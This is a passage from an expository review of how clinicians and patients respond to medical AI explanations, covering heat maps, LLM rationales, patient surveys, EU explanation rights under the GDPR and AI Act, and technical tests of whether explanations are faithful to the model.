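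The clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, although the researchers had selected cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Across 100 judgements, that means 14 rejections, so the clinicians accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had actually decided during the pandemic, and the think-aloud sessions suggest that many of these patients were borderline. The clinicians gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, so the survey can't show whether any one format encouraged them to agree.

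Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, used a model that reads intensive care admission notes and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. Of their 32 participants, 25 were nurses and three were doctors. They compared four formats:

- words in the note that LIME identified as important, highlighted in two colours for and against the prediction
- words highlighted by the model's attention weights, internal numbers that control how much the model draws on each word
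- the three most similar past patients
- a text rationale by GPT-4, an LLM, with the main reasons for and against the predicted outcome.

Fifteen participants preferred the text rationale and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 participants complained that the highlights included irrelevant words such as "of" and "with". One participant said that highlights save time for busy hospital staff, while a rationale gives deeper reasoning when there is time to read it.

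Showing similar patients was the least popular format for use in practice, but more participants said that it increased trust than said so about either kind of highlighting. That trust may have been partly misplaced, because the system retrieved only patients who had had the predicted outcome. Cálem and colleagues advise against this one-sided selection.

### Concepts in images of the gut

A heat map shows where a network found something important but not what it found. Concept-based explanations are meant to show this by linking a prediction to ideas that a clinician would recognise. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) asked five gastroenterologists to assess such explanations for a network that classifies images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal but does not name the disease.

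The gastroenterologists saw ordinary Grad-CAM heat maps and two main concept-based methods. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) draws a separate heat map for each concept, such as "polyp" or "instrument". Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) scores how much a concept matters across a group of images. CRP also produced two displays of prototypes, which are typical images that summarise what the network has learned.

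All five participants were experienced and knew about machine learning, but each had a different preference. One chose Grad-CAM and another a grid of prototypes and concepts. A third wanted Grad-CAM for finding abnormalities and CRP for characterising them. The fourth wanted Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV together. The fifth wanted no explanations during procedures and thought they were more useful to scientists. Most agreed that a clinician should see only one type of explanation, to keep the information simple.

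### What the favourites have in common

Formats that mark a location and describe it briefly did well, as did formats that resemble clinicians' existing paperwork. Wagner and Schlippe suggest that physicians' familiarity with radiology reports may explain why the report seemed so complete. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* similarly found that four radiologists favoured text because they report findings region by region. Two neurologists in the same study wanted no more than three to five key facts.

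In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 physicians made simulated diagnoses with the help of a conversational AI. They most trusted and preferred highlighted text, although decision trees took less mental effort. Familiarity may again be the reason, since highlighted text fitted how they usually read clinical information. The researchers detected no significant effect of format on diagnostic accuracy.

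It is less clear that clinicians prefer explanations with few numbers. The text rationales in Hou and Wang's survey had no scores, but one participant said that confidence levels or percentages would make them much more trustworthy. Clinicians in Pavia favoured SHAP, a chart of numerical contributions. They may have preferred it to the tree because they could read it in about half the time.

A survey of surgeons is a clearer exception. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* concerns software that identifies parts of the body during an operation, rather than diagnosis. The surgeons were most satisfied with a map of the AI's certainty (4.18) and a numerical certainty score for each structure (4.08). They were least satisfied with a saliency map, a kind of heat map (3.62). Both maps were overlays on the image, so the surgeons preferred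 seeing how sure the AI was, rather than disliking coloured maps in general. Intensive care staff and radiologists also asked for certainty information in interviews.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that clinicians generally rated heat maps and other attribution methods positively. In one study, 97 participants from several specialties rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. Heat maps may seem less helpful when a survey also offers a neat box and a written description, but differences in the quality of the maps could also explain why ratings differ between surveys.

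### What a rating measures

Ratings of understandability are self-reports, and other rating questions measure plausibility. *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* asked participants how well the highlighted parts of a retinal scan fitted the AI's diagnosis. A high score does not show that the heatmap was faithful to how the AI reached its diagnosis.

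The text rationales that Hou and Wang's participants liked so much could be plausible without being faithful, because GPT-4 wrote them from the admission note and another model's prediction of whether the patient would die. The attention weights came from inside the predicting model, though that does not guarantee that they were faithful. Participants rated them lowest because the highlighted words made little clinical sense. Hou and Wang had checked the examples for clearly incorrect or irrelevant content, so the survey could not show how participants would react to a rationale with an obvious error.

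In the endoscopy study, three of the five gastroenterologists had a positive impression of TCAV and only two had a positive impression of CRP, but CRP revealed a fault in the network. The CRP heat maps suggested that the network associated instruments with normal images, whereas instruments were not significant in the TCAV analysis. Storås and colleagues tested the association by pasting instruments into images that had none. The network's accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, so the presence of an instrument could make it miss disease.

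Their comments help explain why. CRP was more complicated. A busy clinician has little use for a second or third heat map during a procedure, whereas a developer has more time and is looking for faults. One participant also warned that a heat map can lower a doctor's trust in a correct prediction if it highlights an area the doctor considers unimportant.

High ratings also don't show that an explanation improves diagnoses. In the imaging review, the more rigorous studies checked physicians' answers, and their results were less favourable to heat maps than the questionnaire results were.

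### Preferred answers and safe answers

Researchers have much more data on which LLM answers clinicians prefer than on which explanation formats they prefer. On the online platform MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), clinicians compare two answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. They choose the better answer and score both from −2 to +2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. Negative scores mean that an answer is unsafe, misleading or otherwise inadequate. In *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 of these choices by 736 clinicians, covering 13 models, and found that models clinicians often preferred could still have many failing scores.

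A longer paper by the same team, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), extends the analysis to 26,804 choices. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%. The models did not all answer the same questions, so differences in case difficulty may explain some of the gap.

Comparing each clinician's choice with the same clinician's scores avoids much of that problem. Elhassan and colleagues had the data to do this for 5,168 choices. In 46.0% of them, the clinician had scored the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one, mostly because the two scores were tied. The chosen answer scored lower in only 4.0%. For accuracy, the corresponding figures were 39.0% and 2.1%. Clinicians therefore seldom chose an answer they considered more harmful. Much more often, they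 considered the two equally safe and chose on other grounds.

To find out what those grounds were, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the choices from different features of the answers. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the choices under the fitted model, and ℓ₀ is the log-likelihood under a model that ignores all the features. A value of 0 means the features don't help predict the choices, and 1 means perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588. Whether an answer refused the request or told the user to seek further care made almost no difference.

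Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features and conclude that these explain slightly more of the preferences than safety does. But the surface and safety features overlap a good deal, since all the features together gave 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate values. Completeness also affects safety in medicine, because an answer that leaves out a warning can cause harm, so we can't conclude from these results that clinicians value style above safety. The results do show that a preference vote alone often doesn't indicate which answer is safer, and a vote for an explanation format could have the same weakness.

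### Perceived ability and benchmark scores

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, asked whether physicians' impressions of LLMs match the models' scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test cases. Six LLMs and eight physicians worked on nine invented cases. For each case, they questioned a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis with reasons and a treatment plan. The researchers evened out the writing style so that it would not reveal which LLM or physician had written each analysis. A separate group of 37 physicians then ranked the analyses and scored them on seven qualities.

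The physicians generally saw models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but this trend seemed to level off among the best models. Xu and colleagues report that a flexible curve fit the results very closely. With only six models, a fit that close can occur by chance, so the levelling off is uncertain.

Xu and colleagues estimated how strongly each quality of an analysis affected its rank. Clinical acceptability, meaning whether the analysis would be workable and safe in practice, had the largest effect (coefficient 0.58). The logic of the questions put to the patient came second (0.44) and had a larger effect than diagnostic accuracy (0.36). The effect of acceptability is not surprising, since it is close to an overall verdict. The weight given to the questions is more striking because the benchmark, DiagnosisArena, counted only whether a model's first diagnosis was correct.

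In a rare neurological case, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right disease, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis with evidence. In another case, a physician objected that an LLM had suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. For these physicians, the reasons for a diagnosis included how the model had gathered its evidence, which a heat map or a paragraph written afterwards may leave out. The physicians could see the correct diagnosis while they judged. In practice they would not have it, so a wrong diagnosis reached through sensible questions might persuade them more than it did in this study.

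## What patients ask for in surveys and focus groups

Patients seldom take part in tests of explanations, but researchers have often asked for their opinions of medical AI. *Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Kuppanda, 2026) reviewed 59 such studies on medical images alone. Much of this work is about whether patients accept AI rather than what they want explained. In the largest survey, patients around the world answered a question about explanations. In focus groups and interviews, smaller numbers of patients described what they wanted in their own words.

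### A survey in 43 countries

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Between February and November 2023, hospital staff handed out a paper questionnaire in 26 languages and left copies in waiting rooms. Of the 12,563 patients who answered the question about explanations, 70.2% preferred an explainable AI to a black box, a system whose reasoning people cannot follow, even if the explainable AI was slightly less accurate. This preference varied little with age, gender, health or knowledge of AI.

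The sample is large but not representative. Any adult patient who came across the form and could complete it unaided could take part, and Busch and colleagues think few eligible patients did. About half the forms came from radiology departments, whose patients tend to be in more stable condition than others. Only about 200 respondents described their health as very poor, and they were much warier of AI: 26.0% of them would trust a highly accurate AI to make vital decisions for them, compared with 50.4% of patients in very good health. Answers differed so much between hospitals that Busch and colleagues did not compare countries.

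It is unclear from the 70.2% figure what these patients would want to see. In a press release about the survey, Hellmich (2025) describes explainable AI as letting users see the steps that lead to its conclusions. Common formats such as heat maps and SHAP charts don't show those steps. Patients who preferred explainable AI may have had in mind one of these formats, a few sentences in plain language, or a doctor who could follow the system's reasoning and vouch for it. Patients who would accept a slight loss of accuracy also might not accept a larger one.

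The wording of the question matters too. Busch and colleagues cite a US survey in which only 42% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with a highly accurate AI diagnosis without an explanation. The two results are compatible, because a patient can prefer an explanation and still be comfortable without one. Hellmich adds that attitudes may have changed since 2023 because large language models have improved so much, and that a follow-up survey with the same questionnaire is under way.

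### Questions about the patient's own case

Patients who can ask their own questions often ask about themselves. In a two-hour workshop reported in *Patient Perspective on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Foresman, Biro and colleagues, 2024), 17 patients and relatives worked in small groups to discuss five uses of AI, including a chatbot that messages patients about their laboratory results. One participant said that a patient's next question would be why a value was out of range, and that the AI could not answer it without knowing the patient's diet, sleep and daily habits, which a doctor could ask about.

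*Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025) found that users of an online tool that predicts the outcome of fertility treatment asked the same kind of question, about their own medical conditions and about factors the model did not include. Feature attribution cannot answer such questions, because it only divides the prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose the woman with the cough also has asthma, which the pneumonia model does not include. Her SHAP chart will have no bar for asthma and no indication that the model lacks this information. She may conclude that asthma makes no difference to her risk.

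Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) ran three online focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*. Over two days, 42 US patients typed their answers to questions about four AI tools for heart care. One participant wanted to know "that people like me have been represented in the tests". Clinicians have a similar concern when they ask which patients the developers left out of the training data.

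Patients and clinicians differ more over which factors they want to see. Most of the Australian intensive-care staff preferred factors they could act on. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, showed 18 patients a tool that predicts the risk of depression after childbirth. The patients generally wanted to see every factor, including those nobody could change. The wording needed improvement because the tool took names such as "thyroid preparations" and "hyperemesis" (severe vomiting in pregnancy) straight from the medical record. Some factors, such as marital status and weight, were sensitive. One health professional suggested showing what lowered the patient's risk as well as what raised it.

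Some people want the underlying data too. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* reports interviews about software that infers a person's mental state from sources such as phones and wearable sensors. The interviewees included 20 adolescents and 20 caregivers, mostly parents. Some asked for the raw data along with a clear summary, even if they might not understand every technical detail. One caregiver expected to work through the data and wanted the system to show "how and why you came up with this". Only two adolescents and four caregivers brought up the need to see which variables had contributed to a result.

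Seven of the 20 adolescents said they would trust an output that matched their own beliefs or experience. This checks whether the output is plausible, which has some value in mental health because how a person feels is part of the evidence, but it can also mislead. One adolescent said that if the output matched a feeling that was just beginning, "I would just feel like I would latch onto the idea more". The software may then strengthen the feeling that the patient uses to check it.

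### Certainty, checking and next steps

Patients want to know how often an AI system is wrong. A participant in the workshop by Foresman and colleagues asked for the failure rate of software that reads X-rays and other scans, because general assurances that AI is effective were too easy to find. Some patients also care about the kind of error. In the 43-country survey, 46.5% preferred an AI that misses fewer diseases, and 36.3% preferred one that raises fewer false alarms. Clinicians made a similar point when they objected to a single summary of accuracy.

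The patients whom Benda and colleagues interviewed ideally wanted to know how accurate the tool was for them individually. Nobody can give them that figure, because developers measure accuracy by counting right and wrong predictions across many people. The nearest substitute is accuracy among patients of a similar age and medical history, which developers can calculate only if they tested the tool on enough such patients. One interviewee would assume that any prediction in her patient portal, the website where patients read their records, was accurate for her.

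Risk estimates were hard to interpret, regardless of their accuracy. The depression tool recommended a referral to mental health care when the risk was above 30%. One patient assumed that preventive treatment would start at 75 or 80 and asked what would happen to the people in the middle. She also imagined scoring 100, thinking she had passed, and then wondering why the doctor had come to talk to her. A high score is good on most tests, and a percentage alone does not show that here it means a higher risk.

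The patient also feared that a high score might lead child protection services to take her child away. A health professional looking at a risk of 32% wanted to know whether to call the obstetrician, a social worker or a psychiatrist. Both needed the tool to connect the number to an action. Naming the right service would be enough for the clinician, but the patient would also need to know who can see the score and what they are allowed to do with it, which no explanation of the model covers.

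Patients also ask who has checked the result, a question clinicians rarely ask because they do the checking. Kuppanda found that 48 of the 59 imaging studies reported that participants wanted AI to support clinicians rather than decide alone. In the 43-country survey, 72.9% of respondents wanted physicians to make the final decision with AI's help even if the two were equally accurate, while 6.6% wanted physicians without AI and 4.4% wanted AI without physicians.

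*Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 34 patients in Germany, who imagined needing a brain scan because a doctor suspected multiple sclerosis. All but three would choose a radiology practice that used AI, provided that radiologists remained responsible for the diagnosis. Many wanted the radiologist to examine the images and form an independent opinion, rather than just take a quick look to see whether the AI's answer was plausible. If the radiologist then doubted the AI's diagnosis, most patients would seek a third opinion.

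These patients expected the doctor to do the explaining too, including what AI is, how to judge its results and what the patient gains from it, but they doubted that this would happen. Several feared that doctors would come to rely on the AI, approve its results at a glance and spend less time with patients. The workshop participants also preferred to hear a diagnosis from a person. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average comfort was 4.00 with AI that reads scans and 1.68 with a computer-generated doctor announcing a new diagnosis on a video call.

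In the heart-care focus groups, 31 of the 42 participants thought it important for the clinician to explain how an AI result had led to a decision about their care. This is a request to explain the clinician's decision, and the AI's output is only one part of that decision. A radiologist could meet the request by saying, "The software marked this area, I looked at it and agree, and I'd like a second scan to be sure." She would need a sound basis for agreeing with the software, but she would not need to know how the network arrived at its score. Explaining would also take time, and a health professional interviewed by Benda and colleagues asked how much.

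### What patients respond to on a label

When patients are asked what matters to them but don't have to choose, almost everything sounds important. In the heart-care focus groups, 33 of the 42 participants agreed that AI software needs a label, similar in purpose to the labels on food or medicines. The same team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, then ran two experiments with 340 US patients to test which facts on such a label influence patients' decisions (Zhu, 2026, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*). The experiments used a hypothetical smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots.

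In the first experiment, each participant saw 16 pairs of labels and chose, for each pair, which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight respects, so Zhu could estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant.

| Difference between the labels | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use (percentage points) |
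|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval stated | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High instead of low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Checking by a clinician stated | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care stated | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing by opt-in instead of opt-out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Endorsement by medical experts stated | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety audits | +0.1 | +0.7 |

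A value of +19.3 means that stating the approval raised the chance that participants would pick that device by 19.3 percentage points. Neither effect of the safety audits was statistically significant. Checking by a clinician had the largest effect on willingness to use the device, which agrees with what patients say in focus groups.

The order of the other rows is less certain. For approval, Zhu compared a label that had a favourable statement with one that didn't mention it. For accuracy, both labels gave figures, but one set was worse. A wider gap between the high and low figures would probably have made accuracy look more important.

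The small effect of external validation is surprising, because patients in focus groups had asked for evidence from people like themselves. External validation means testing a model on patients from outside the group that supplied its training data, and it is one of the better signs that the model will work elsewhere. Patients may not have recognised the term as an answer to their request, or they may have cared less about it once they had to give up something else.

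The effects also varied between groups. Stating that a clinician checks the results raised willingness to use the device by 30.1 points among participants aged 55 or over and by 13 to 14 points among younger ones. High accuracy added 21.4 points among people who read health information easily but only 7.7 among those who found it harder. A label that relies on accuracy figures may therefore be less useful to the patients who need help understanding it.

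In the second experiment, participants rated single labels, and in 84.2% of the ratings they agreed that the label was easy to understand, though their understanding was self-reported rather than tested. In 62.6% of ratings, they said they would still seek a second opinion. A label also describes the device as a whole, so a patient can learn from it how often the app is right but not why it sent her a particular alert.

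### How much detail patients want

Patients disagree about how much they want to know. About half the participants in the German focus groups accepted black-box AI as long as it performed better than the alternatives. One said of not understanding the technology, "I don't care, as long as it works." The others wanted people to be able to reconstruct how the AI had reached its result, so that they could trust it, investigate a wrong diagnosis and decide who was responsible. The last two purposes might not require giving the patient an explanation, since an investigator could read it after something had gone wrong.

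Some patients would rather not hear about the AI. *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy* reports interviews with patients whose doctors had used AI while examining their bowel. Some would have liked written information beforehand, partly so they could refuse. Others saw AI as one tool among many, and one said that being told about it "just creates more questions", such as whether the examination would hurt more. Participants suggested keeping any information short. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) found a similar range, from patients who expected a clear account of how the AI works and how safe it is to others who saw no need for informed consent if the results were sound.

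A doctor in the British ECG study said that explanations make most patients more anxious. The colonoscopy interviews suggest that this is true of some patients, but they don't show that it is true of most. The doctors interviewed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues also thought that patients want accurate systems and a clinician who is responsible for the outcome. The doctors were right about that, though many patients also want to know more.

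Patients also disagree about when they want an explanation. Some of those interviewed by Benda and colleagues wanted to see their depression risk in the portal before an appointment, because appointments are too short to give them time to think. Others wanted someone to sit down and go through it with them. A hospital could offer both, with a brief statement for everyone and further detail for those who ask. But a patient who sees a frightening number in the portal before the appointment has no one to ask about it.

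Most of these studies recruited mainly educated volunteers. Thirty of Karger's 34 participants had the school certificate that qualifies Germans for university, 34 of the 42 people in the heart-care groups had at least a bachelor's degree, and so did 78% of those in Zhu's experiments. Other patients may ask for failure rates and raw data less often. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) cites surveys in which 22% to 58% of EU citizens had difficulty finding, understanding or using the health information they needed.

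### Legal rights to an explanation

In the European Union, patients may have a right to an explanation under two laws, the older of which is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. In a commentary, AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, derives the GDPR's right to an explanation from these two provisions together.

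Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22, which covers "solely" automated decisions, because a clinician usually remains the formal decision maker. If a radiologist reviews the AI's output and signs the report, the decision is no longer solely automated, though it is unclear how thorough the review has to be. The human check that patients ask for can therefore weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

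Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation using an AI system, such as a hospital. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Most of the heart-care participants wanted something similar from their clinicians. The right applies only when the decision is based on the AI's output and has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right still applies when a doctor is involved.

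But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most diagnostic software becomes high-risk through Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws that includes those on medical devices. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes the rule that AI that is a product under those laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an independent conformity assessment. Software that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray can therefore be high-risk without being listed in Annex III, and in that case Article 86 gives the patient no right to an explanation. Ankolekar describes the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, which is broader than the wording of Article 86 supports.

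The text of Annex III published by the Future of Life Institute lists AI systems that decide the order in which emergency patients receive care (triage) and systems that assess risk or set prices for health insurance. The European Commission also includes AI that evaluates whether someone is eligible for preventive screening. AI that only identifies people who need preventive care is not included unless someone uses its output to influence access to the service.

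| Use of AI | Position under the AI Act | Can Article 86 apply? | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray | Annex I, if the device needs independent assessment | Not on this basis | 2 August 2028 |
| Setting the order of care for emergency patients | Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding who is eligible for screening | Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
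| Only identifying people who need preventive care | Outside the Annex III category for access to services | Not on this basis | None on this basis |

Whether Article 86 applies to a prediction can depend on how the prediction is used. It does not apply if a radiologist uses the estimate of 0.60 to help diagnose the woman with the cough, but it may apply if an emergency department uses a system intended for triage to decide how long she waits.

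The dates in the table come from a recent amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Without the amendment, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the later date for AI embedded in medical devices.

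It is less clear when patients can start using Article 86. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests the delay does not affect it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the delayed sections, so a hospital might argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

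In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act gives patients prompt access to their electronic health information. As Benda and colleagues note, a patient may see an AI risk prediction before discussing it with anyone. The right to see the prediction does not necessarily include a right to an explanation of it.

Neither European law specifies what makes an explanation usable for a patient. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A patient who wants to understand a diagnosis may need something else. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the patient's alternatives. Hospitals could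 check after the appointment whether patients can answer questions about these points. The list does not include who checked the result, although patients have asked for human checking more consistently than for any explanation format.

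## Technical tests of whether explanations match the model

Doctors and patients can compare an explanation with what they know about the illness, but they cannot see whether it reflects how the model reached its diagnosis. Researchers can test this without involving users by changing the model, the patient's data or the model's written reasoning and checking whether the output or the explanation changes as it should.

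### Randomising the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed what became a standard test of heat maps. Researchers replace the trained network's weights, the numbers it learned from past cases, with random ones and draw the heat map again. Doing this to the network that read the X-ray of the woman with the cough would erase everything it had learned about pneumonia. If the new heat map still marked her lower right lung, the mark would have to come from shapes in the picture. In a related test, researchers train the network on shuffled diagnoses, which should also change the map.

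Sarpong and Commey note that two methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the weight test. They warn that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. A map that changes with the weights can still mark the wrong area. Outsiders cannot run these tests on closed models such as ChatGPT, because only the developer can change the weights.

In 2021 and 2022, researchers benchmarked heat maps on chest X-rays, partly by comparing them with the known locations of disease. Such comparisons measure plausibility (whether a heat map highlights the area a clinician would expect), not faithfulness (whether it shows what the model actually used). Larger networks do not consistently produce heat maps that do better on these comparisons, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), whose tests included X-rays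 of collapsed lungs.

Lago and colleagues compared two kinds of heat map on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known position. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and records the effect on the output. Eigen CAM shows the strongest overall patterns in the network's internal grids. Both maps changed when the researchers disturbed the network or the image, but the network's accuracy also changed consistently only with Ablation CAM, so they judged it more faithful. One of their examples shows that researchers have not settled what counts as success. Erasing the most highlighted area changed the heat map a great deal but not the prediction. Lago and colleagues count this in the map's favour, although the map would score poorly on a test based on changes in the prediction.

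### Covering what a heat map marks

In a deletion test, researchers cover the most highlighted part of the image and run the model again. Suppose that covering the red patch on the woman's X-ray lowers the model's estimate from 0.60 to 0.20, while covering a patch of the same size elsewhere lowers it only to 0.55. Then the heat map has marked something the model used. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most highlighted parts first. If the heat map matches the model, the estimate should rise quickly.

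Both tests can mislead because the altered image may not resemble any real patient's. A network that was never trained on X-rays with a black rectangle over one lung may lower its estimate because the image is unfamiliar, even if the rectangle hides nothing important. Hooker and colleagues tried to remedy this by retraining the network on covered images, and found that several attribution methods performed little better than a random ranking. However, retraining produces a different network from the one whose explanation was being tested.

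Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of covering for removed image regions matters. Their network sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. For each of 116 test scans, they removed the image in steps of 5%, starting with the regions a heat map marked as most important, and recorded the network's confidence at each step. A smaller area under the resulting curve means a more faithful map. They replaced the removed regions with extreme black or white values, or with the lowest intensity in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the regions out of the network's calculations.

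| How the regions were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When the covering was black, the heat maps did almost no better than a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM meant to be more faithful, did slightly worse. With attention masking, all three were clearly better than random. A developer who tested only with black squares could conclude that a heat map was worthless when the test was at fault. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changes with the covering. This change is less certain for the two best methods, because their confidence intervals overlap in every row.

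Attention masking avoids the strange images, but it works only for networks built on attention. The network also classified just 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should be as faithful to a poor model as to a good one, though they accept that the ranking might differ for a stronger model. Most of the maps they designed to explain a particular diagnosis marked the lesion in malignant cases, yet their deletion scores differed widely, so a radiologist could not have told from the maps which ones were more faithful.

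Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each possible diagnosis, while some other methods show only which regions the network uses in general. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. So part of its advantage came from making maps specific to each diagnosis.

Altered patient records can be just as unrealistic. If software changes a pregnant patient's sex to male to test whether sex affected the diagnosis, the model must assess a patient who could not exist. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds that an explanation may have little clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive edit. It therefore separates faithfulness from the ability to name a realistic change that would lead to a different diagnosis, and a model may do well on one but badly on the other.

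### Removing the reasons an LLM gives

Researchers can test a text rationale in a similar way, by deleting a finding it cites and asking the question again. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each quoting a phrase from the question. The researchers then replaced one phrase at a time with "REDACTED" and ran the model again.

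Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often settle on an answer and then add reasons that did not produce it. Their own example suggests that the answer may instead survive because the remaining text still supports it. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and white blood cells full of microbes, which point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. Redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" removes little information, because the next sentence includes his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even without this repetition, a doctor who had used all three clues would probably keep the diagnosis after losing one. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower limit on how much the stated reasons influence the answer.

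They also report that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, which would be stronger evidence against the explanations. But the percentages they compare come from groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly at first, and 5% of removals made those answers wrong. It answered eight incorrectly, and 31% of removals corrected them. That is about 4.6 questions lost and 2.5 gained, so the removals did more harm than good. The other two models also lost more than they gained. Accuracy fell by two percentage points for ChatGPT-5 and five for Gemini. For Claude, the paper gives a fall of one point in the text and eight in a table, and the table fits the other figures better.

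Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 MedQA questions with six models: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and two models specialised in medicine, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model named up to five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept's mention from the question and calculated a causal faithfulness score:

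$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

Bolla and colleagues work through the case of a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone. Removing the small jaw and cleft palate from the question did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. Three of the five cited concepts counted as causal, for a score of 0.60. Two of the three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions. Their summary of the case does not mention either among the baby's findings, so it is unclear what removing them from the question involved.

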